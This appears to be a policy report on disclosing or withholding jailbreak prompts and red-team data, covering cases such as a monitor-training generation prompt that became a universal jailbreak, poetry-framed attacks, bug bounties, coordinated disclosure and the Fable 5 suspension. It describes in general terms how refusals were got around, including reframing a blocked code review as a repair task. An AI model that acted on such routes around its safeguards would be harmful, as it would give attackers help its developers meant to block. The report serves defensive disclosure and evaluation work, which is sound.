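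Publishing a prompt that generates test data could also mean publishing a jailbreak. A well-guarded model would normally refuse to write some of what such a prompt asks for. If it complies, the prompt has got past its safeguards, and a few changes might turn it into a template for other harmful requests. The risk is much smaller if the prompt works only on a model with few safeguards, since that model would have complied with a plain request too.

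Defenders can use the same properties, as Peng and colleagues did when they trained detectors on generated variants of a single attack. A generation prompt also lets a developer replace a test once models have learned its questions. But defenders don't need an especially powerful prompt for this. They can use a permissive model and write harmless examples alongside the attacks, whereas an attacker mainly needs attacks that work.

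Many generation prompts are too ordinary to be worth withholding. Anyone could think of showing a model some harmful requests and asking for more, as Wei and colleagues did. The questions a model wrote without preparation in the NodeSyn study also rarely caused failures. The case for withholding a generation prompt is stronger if well-guarded models comply with it, or if many of the attacks it produces succeed against them. Researchers can test both before they publish.

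## What researchers have withheld, and their reasons

Researchers who withhold attack prompts usually want to prevent misuse, but they may also want to keep a test valid, protect a product or obey the law. The motive affects what they hold back, from whom and for how long.

| Motive | What to hold back | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Attacks that still work, and tools that make new ones | Attackers, but not the model's developer | Until nobody uses a vulnerable model |
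| Keep a test valid | Every test prompt, even the harmless ones | Above all, developers whose models will take the test | Until the test is retired |
| Protect a product | Costly training data and embarrassing results | Competitors, customers and the press | As long as the secret has commercial value |
| Obey the law | Personal data, or text with a licence that forbids sharing | Anyone without a legal right to it | As long as the law applies |

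Preventing misuse can conflict with preserving prompts as test questions. Suppose a red team has a story that gets a model to write a forged sick note. Sending the story to the model's developer would help prevent misuse, because the developer could block it. But the developer might also train the model on the story, which would make it less useful as a test question.

Legal limits often affect only part of a corpus, so a team can delete a phone number or drop a source with a restrictive licence and publish the rest. Commercial motives are harder to document because companies seldom state them. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives to keep the findings private, because the findings can include embarrassing or sensitive details.

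### A generation prompt that was due for release

In 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper was building monitors to detect misbehaviour by AI agents. Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt to generate synthetic training data for the monitors and planned to publish the code. That September, the prompt proved easy to turn into a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper later wrote about disclosure with Adam Gleave.

Barton-Cooper began reporting the problem to the affected companies the same month. In 2026 Barton-Cooper published the findings with the most dangerous parts removed:

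| Subject | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| The template | The families of technique it combines | Its wording, and how the techniques fit together |
| Test results | Success rates for 23 models from seven companies | – |
| Tests with one component removed | The effect of removing each of six components, identified only by number | What the components are |
| Harmful answers | Headings and short excerpts | Quantities, procedures and technical settings |

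Barton-Cooper does not intend to publish the template. Affected companies can have it, and several already do. Those companies and government AI safety institutes can also apply for an unredacted account by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

Barton-Cooper published this much mainly because earlier papers had already described every technique in the template. Barton-Cooper also thought the results for each model could help companies improve their defences, and that the public should know such templates still work.

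Barton-Cooper was unsure how much detail was safe. A reader might rebuild the attack from the general description, and attackers might use the success rates to find the weakest models. FAR.AI had already published its leaderboard at a similar level of detail, but that precedent doesn't show that the detail is harmless.

Even if every technique in Barton-Cooper's template is public, the template is worth withholding for requests about weapons, because an attacker could use it without FAR.AI's random search software or any skill. Still, it got no harmful answers from the newer Claude models, so it would mostly help someone attack models that are easy to break in other ways. FAR.AI's search, for example, found universal jailbreaks on poorly protected models with few resources by combining known techniques.

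The redactions also hinder defensive work. Readers can see that the attack almost stopped working on several models without component 1, but only people with the full account can identify that component and build a defence around it.

It is also hard to say when the secrecy should end. Some developers have fixed the weakness, while others have since released new models that still have it. Old copies of open-weight models will stay vulnerable for good, so a researcher who waited for every model to be fixed would never publish.

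Barton-Cooper advises other researchers to ask, before releasing a tool, how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak. This applies to data generators and testing software as well as to attack prompts. The advice is sensible because a tool's purpose is a poor guide to its risk. This generation prompt was meant to help train a defence, so a reviewer who looked only for attack tools could easily have approved it.

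### Two studies that withheld their prompts

*ADVERSA*, a study from March 2026, also withheld its attack prompts, but its author did not warn any company. An attacking model held 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 and obtained harmful answers in four of them. The author also withheld descriptions of two of the five harmful requests. Researchers who want to replicate the work can ask for the full material, and verified safety researchers can get summaries of those two requests.

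The author did not contact Anthropic, Google or OpenAI about the successful attacks in *ADVERSA*, because the framings were widely known and not specific to those companies' models. Barton-Cooper tried to reach every affected company, even though the template in that case contained no new technique either. Contacting the companies was the better choice because a company may know that a kind of framing sometimes works without knowing which wording defeats its current model. Three of the four *ADVERSA* successes came from the first message and got top marks from all three judges, so a company could have checked them in minutes.

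The author also made an odd choice about what to release, withholding the successful prompts but, according to the paper's list of contributions, releasing the attacking model that wrote them. Someone with that model can produce new attacks after a company has blocked the old ones. They also don't have to rely on GPT-4, which refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in early trials. The author expects people to use the tools mainly for defence, and justifies the release on that basis.

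The attacking model may not be very dangerous in practice. In early trials with longer conversations, it lost track of its goal after about 15 turns and started thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". Even so, withholding a few prompts does little to prevent misuse if the model that generated them is public.

The second study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), reported that 20 harmful requests written as poems succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models. The researchers also used a language model to turn 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety test, into verse. This raised the average attack success rate from 8.08% to 43.07%.

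The paper omits the harmful poems and the full generation prompt. It substitutes a harmless poem about a baker's oven, and the only reason it gives is "to maintain safety". It doesn't explain how other researchers could get the data or mention any warning to the companies, although the team may have sent one.

In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a Schneier on Security blog post from the same month, the security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision. He wanted the team to release its data but did not explain why.

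Errors in the paper are a good reason to let someone check the data. The text gives success rates of 45–55% for Anthropic's models on the 20 poems, while the table lists 45%, 35% and 10%. The abstract reports that verse made attacks up to 18 times as successful, while the introduction reports up to three times. These may be slips in the writing. Bisconti and colleagues chose open-weight judge models so that outsiders could audit the results, but they can't repeat the test without the poems.

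Withholding the poems probably does little to stop people from copying the technique, because it is in the paper's title and the paper describes the rules in the generation prompt. The finished poems still warrant some caution, because eight of the 20 concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Giving them to a few qualified testers would have allowed a check without making them public.

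### Why Anthropic published its attacks in 2022

Anthropic made the opposite decision about the 38,961 attacks that its crowdworkers wrote. Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against.

The researchers wanted to encourage openness about red teaming, so that the field could learn about failures faster. They expected their attack data to help others build detectors and automated attack methods, and other researchers were already making good use of a smaller public collection, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. Few groups could afford to collect such data themselves. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000. With staff time and computing, the total was at least ten times that, or about $15 or more per attack.

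On the other side, someone could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model. The team had the recent example of an independent researcher who, in June 2022, trained a model on posts from an offensive internet forum and put it into use. The data could also reveal unknown weaknesses in deployed systems, upset readers or contain personal information. The team also worried that people would pick out the worst answers and give the company bad press, a commercial motive for secrecy that it deserves credit for disclosing.

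Ganguli and colleagues concluded that the research benefits of release outweighed the potential harm. They had consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that used language models, who generally favoured release. They still felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

The team used a filter to find addresses, phone numbers, identity numbers and similar details, and removed every match from the release. This was a precaution, as the model had invented some of these details. The team also withheld the classifier that had scored the answers for harmlessness, and gave no reason. It reported that no export controls or other regulatory restrictions applied to the data.

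Later work bears out both the hopes and the fears about public attack data. Oblakov and colleagues list Anthropic's attacks among the training sources for HiveTraceGuard-Pro (2026), while *ADVERSA*'s attacking model learned partly from examples based on three other public collections. Neither case settles whether Anthropic was right to publish its attacks. The published record will always make releasing such data look safer than it is, because criminals, unlike researchers, don't cite the data they use.

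The decision is also a weak precedent for synthetic corpora. Other groups could not easily have replaced Anthropic's data in 2022, but developers can now generate their own attacks at low cost, so withholding a synthetic corpus deprives defenders of less. A corpus of templates that beat today's best-protected models would also be far more useful to an attacker than Anthropic's data, which came from crowdworkers with no special expertise, mostly in conversations of one to four turns with Anthropic's own research models.

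### Applications, use agreements and secret tests

Some researchers release only part of their work, or share it only with certain people. To prevent misuse, Diao and colleagues ask researchers to apply for access to AutoRed's 7,162 prompts, and promise to check that each applicant will use them only for safety research.

The appendix of the same paper prints the generation prompts, which weakens this protection. The team had a model write 100,000 prompts from the viewpoints of invented people and another 100,000 without them. The first batch contained 373 prompts with a predicted score of five or six, and the second contained 26. Anyone who reads the paper can use the better method, but they would still have to find the few hundred high-scoring prompts among 100,000, while an approved applicant gets thousands already sorted.

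A slow or strict application process would also hinder defenders, who can use the prompts to train models to refuse attacks. Diao and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on 2,000 of the easier AutoRed prompts, paired with refusals, and 7,000 ordinary examples. The success rate of the harder prompts fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. More usefully, the success rate of a different attack method, ReNeLLM, fell from 44.55% to 19.35%. A third method's success rate rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%.

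Users must accept a use agreement before they can download WildJailbreak. The agreement sets out what they may do, but a criminal can accept it as easily as anyone else. Reviewing applications can keep some people out, though it takes staff time and favours applicants from well-known institutions. The agreement has not stopped defenders from using WildJailbreak, which supplied the harmful requests for ReSI's training loop.

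Oblakov and colleagues released the HiveTraceGuard-Pro detector under an open licence but withheld its training corpus, test sets and evaluation code. They gave no reason in their availability statement, and any of the four motives would fit: the corpus contains attacks, competitors could copy it, the tests would lose value if other developers trained on them, and the team hadn't finished checking the licence of every source. Without knowing the motive, outsiders can't tell what would have to change before the team could release the corpus.

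Because the tests are private, outsiders also have to trust the team's account of them. The detector caught 99.9% of attacks in the team's own Russian test, but at least 27.1% of that test overlapped with the training data. The team found and reported the overlap itself. A less careful developer could have published only the 99.9% figure, and outsiders could not have corrected it.

The team also held back one small, unusual test set until the final version was ready, so the results could not influence development. The detector wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies in that set, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% in the two sets that had guided development. Good results on familiar tests may therefore not carry over to unfamiliar text.

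MLCommons keeps some of AILuminate's prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Secrecy makes a test harder to memorise, but the test may still cover too little. A public set of prose prompts missed models' weakness to prompts written in verse, which Bisconti and colleagues found, and a secret set of prose prompts would have missed it too.

### How often researchers withhold material

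The closest thing to a count comes from a neighbouring field. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers from 2023–2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems by themselves. They recorded what each paper's authors did with their code:

| Decision | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Released no code but printed offensive prompts | 6 | 11% |
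| Declined to release the code or restricted access, for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Open refusal was therefore rare, even among the 31 papers that addressed the question or printed prompts. Only four of these (13%) reported withholding code for security reasons. For the 23 silent papers, researchers may have withheld their code on purpose or never thought about releasing it.

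Few authors took other precautions either. They acknowledged in 57% of the papers that someone could misuse their agent, but they reported a concrete measure to reduce that risk in only 15%. In 91%, they described safeguards that, in Happe and Cito's words, "protect the experiment, not the public", such as running the agent in an isolated system.

Researchers may become less likely to say nothing about possible harm. By 2026, six major security conferences reserved the right to reject papers that didn't meet their ethics requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, requires authors to list what they have done to reduce harm or, failing that, the risks that remain. Most of the 54 papers came out before these rules.

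Lent and colleagues reviewed 80 language-security papers and found that 36% had no usable code. That figure doesn't measure deliberate secrecy, because it includes papers with broken links and empty code repositories. Some of those researchers presumably meant to publish their code and never finished. Only 37% of the papers mentioned possible misuse, so fear of misuse can't be assumed to explain the missing code.

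Neither review shows how often researchers withhold attack corpora. Lent and colleagues recorded whether code was available, but not whether prompts were, and many of the papers they reviewed were about attacks on older models such as BERT, which classify text and don't hold conversations. Their search terms, such as "backdoor" and "inversion", would miss much of the work on jailbreaks. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, the kind of publication most likely to contain a set of attack prompts.

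Both reviews also count only published papers, so they miss the collections that AI companies keep for their own testing and training, and any researcher who found a dangerous prompt and published nothing about it.

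## Sharing withheld prompts with developers and other researchers

A researcher who finds a working jailbreak and tells nobody keeps it from people who would have copied it, but the model stays just as vulnerable to anyone who finds the same weakness independently, which can easily happen. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in some leading models by combining public techniques at random, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. To protect people from these attackers, the researcher has to share the prompt with someone who can fix the model.

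### Coordinated disclosure in software

Responsible disclosure of software flaws, also called coordinated disclosure, usually has four steps:

1. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the company that makes the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. An embargo begins, during which the researcher tells nobody except other affected companies.
3. The company fixes the flaw and sends the fix to its customers.
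4. The researcher publishes the finding and gets credit for it.

The embargo has an end date, usually within a few months. Without one, a company could leave the flaw unfixed for as long as the researcher kept quiet. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, Anthropic aims to share details of flaws it finds in other people's software after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch comes out.

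If several companies have the same flaw, a neutral coordinator can contact them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has done this since 1988.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A jailbreak often works on models from several companies. Barton-Cooper, for example, tested one template on models from seven. Suppose each of seven companies has an 80% chance of fixing the weakness within 60 days, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

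$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21$$

The researcher will probably have to extend the embargo for the slowest company or publish while some models are still vulnerable. A longer embargo also gives attackers more time to discover a template independently. If they do so about once a year on average, the chance that it happens within $t$ days is $1 - e^{-t/365}$, which is about 15% for a 60-day embargo and 39% for a 180-day one.

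It is also hard to tell when a company has fixed a jailbreak, since a reworded version may still work. An embargo with a set end date is therefore more practical than one that lasts until the jailbreak is fixed.

The two sides may also disagree about how serious the problem is. Security teams rate software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no equivalent until 2026.

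Models with public weights are the most difficult case. A template that works on old copies of the model remains dangerous after the embargo ends, so the researcher may have to leave it out of the publication permanently.

### Which companies accept reports

As recently as August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. This was the position in August 2026:

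| Company | Route for jailbreak reports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Application and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for biological weapons | Application and confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Cyber programme for Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement and no payment |
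| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | None identified | Any vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Only accepted participants see the questions. They also get free access to a test copy of the latest model and can submit reports all year round. Anthropic grades the reports against an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion".

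Participants in Anthropic's programme may disclose that it exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's consent to reveal anything else, including jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's agreement, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an attacker could use an unfixed jailbreak and specialist questions about weapons can themselves be informative. But neither reason justifies stopping a researcher from describing a fixed jailbreak in general terms. The agreements also don't make clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, which could leave that company's users exposed.

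Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, is much more open. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may report similar flaws to other companies. The cyber programme for Fable 5 has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, after the US government's action against Fable 5 in June, made Anthropic more open about cyber than biology. The pressure may explain when the programme began, but Anthropic's security bounty already had much the same publication rules.

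The two authors also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak, which is slightly too strong. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form that anyone could use to submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. The page mentioned no payment or deadline for a reply, and the form didn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons.

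Google excludes jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as the rapid-response experiments suggest. Both can be right, since a detector can quickly block one kind of attack while the model's underlying weakness remains. But even a company that needs years to solve the whole problem benefits from hearing about each new attack, so Google's reason doesn't justify having no proper way to report one.

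Researchers who email a developer may not get a substantive response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a legal motive for silence, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this influenced any company's response.

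### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

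The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, read a copy that Anthropic had given her and said the company wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her account in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

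Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day as the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models.

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model tested could do the same.

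These tests are good evidence that the reported examples gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because someone might have used it on harder code and found flaws that other models would miss. Most outsiders also had to rely on the accounts of Anthropic and an expert it had chosen.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new detector that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The detector also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which inconveniences ordinary users to stop a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Still, the company had a working fix in less than three weeks, well within a normal embargo.

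### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

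| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do as much with existing tools | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

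The grader adds the scores and converts the total to a level. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The grader can raise the final level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have helped attackers greatly, but one that found it today would not help them because every security scanner already detects it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would also be CJS-0, based on Anthropic's account of that report.

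Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate what an attacker gains, but it makes the jailbreak's severity score depend on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the score falls even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

The discoverability score could also discourage private reports. A jailbreak gets the lowest score on that criterion if the researcher keeps it secret and the highest if they post it online. If companies deal with severe jailbreaks first, a researcher who reports privately may wait longer for a fix. A company could avoid this by basing its deadlines on the harm the technique would do if it leaked.

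The draft covers only cyberattacks and does not require an outside grader. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but object to companies grading their own failures, because a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to play down successful attacks. By November, work on a common scale had extended beyond Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a rating system similar to CVSS.

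### Proposals for a common channel

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes immediately:

- Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and warn governments and other affected companies at any time.
- Each company should publish its grading rubric in enough detail for a specialist to apply it, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
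- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and defences with one another.

The first change has a partial precedent, which concerned software flaws rather than jailbreaks. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms for Project Glasswing, under which selected organisations use its strongest models to find such flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic did so amid pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that secrecy could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

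Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house as a longer-term measure. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak, notify every affected company and relevant government body at the same time, and help the researcher publish after the embargo. It would also pay bounties from a fund supported by the companies, and publish how long each model's developer took to fix reported jailbreaks.

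A group of 34 authors had made a similar proposal in 2025, which Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard form with the system tested, the time, the steps needed to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, they would also state how often the bad answer appears. A company could then tell a template that works half the time from one that works once in a thousand attempts. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including developers and the sites that distribute models.

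Under the same proposal, companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed testing rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. Researchers need it because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills, four of them now law, and found no safe harbour for people who use AI to test the security of other software.

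In July 2026 researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see it as a first step towards a clearing house. Using CERT/CC avoids the need to build a new institution and win companies' trust from scratch. But the project is at an early stage, and it will work only if AI companies choose to respond.

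The Frontier Model Forum already connects many of the largest companies. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its members had signed by March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Forum published a progress report in February 2026, but in August Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking it to reveal how much its members shared.

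The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dated August 2026, divides the flaws Transluce finds into two groups. A security vulnerability is a reproducible flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that could soon give malicious users meaningful help, and that has a specific and feasible fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw. Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation and bad responses to users in distress. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, since publicity may help customers choose a safer product without helping attackers.

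A jailbreak can be either a behavioural flaw or a security vulnerability. A story template that gets a model to forge sick notes but nothing worse would probably count as a behavioural flaw, but one that also gets help with biological weapons is a universal jailbreak, which Transluce lists as a security vulnerability. Transluce's definition assumes that a fix is feasible, so many jailbreaks don't meet it if Google is right that they take years of work to fix. In practice, a detector that blocks the known template may have to count as the fix.

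| Arrangement | Who can send a report | Who receives it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center (proposed) | Any researcher, using a standard form | Everyone who could help fix the flaw | Someone has to fund and run it |
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Users of the open-source tool | Companies that take part | It can't make a company respond |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Independent researchers and companies outside the Forum |
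| Transluce's policy | Transluce | The developer, sometimes other affected companies, then usually the public | Flaws that other people find |

Transluce makes an exception for details that would mostly help attackers, and may withhold them, especially when the model has public weights.

### Checking results when the prompts are secret

Telling the developer about a weakness can get it fixed, but it doesn't let other researchers check the claim. They can check it in three ways without making the prompts public.

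The most thorough is vetted access, in which the researcher gives the full material to people who apply and have a good reason to see it. AutoRed's developers do this, as does Barton-Cooper. Recipients can look for duplicates, reread the answers and try the prompts on new models. The researcher has to judge each application, and every additional recipient could leak the material. If 50 people each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

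$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Fewer recipients means less risk, but it leaves out more students and independent testers, who may include some of the best attackers.

Alternatively, the researcher can give the prompts to a single independent tester, who repeats the experiment and publishes the result. For Fable 5, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the new detector was added. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders could trust that verdict more if the centre published its own results and methods.

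The tester needn't check every prompt. If 5% of a large corpus is faulty, a random sample of 60 prompts has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty item:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The tester should choose the sample, because the researcher might pick the prompts that worked best. Using a different judge also helps, because the original judge would repeat its mistakes. Replication requires staff time and model access, and replicating weapons research also requires a specialist. Researchers without funding or contacts may not find a tester, and people who can't see the prompts have to trust whichever tester the researchers choose.

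Published summaries take the least effort and reach the most people. Gray Swan, for example, keeps its test items private but publishes results and methods. A useful summary gives the number of prompts, the kinds of technique, the exact model versions, the date and the judge's error rate. Readers can use it to compare models but can't check the prompts for near-duplicates.

Transluce aims for something between a summary and full release. It publishes representative examples that others can reproduce but may hold back some attack prompts. After the developer announces a fix, Transluce can test the unpublished prompts. If they still work and the published ones don't, the developer has blocked the published prompts without fixing the wider weakness.

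A researcher who publishes only a summary can also let readers check the prompts later. The researcher adds some random text to the complete set and runs it through a program that produces a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would be different if even one letter changed. The researcher then publishes the hash with the results. The random text stops anyone from testing guesses at the prompts against the hash. If the prompts become safe to release, readers can confirm that they match the set the researcher had when the results came out. Until then, readers can't judge the quality of the prompts.
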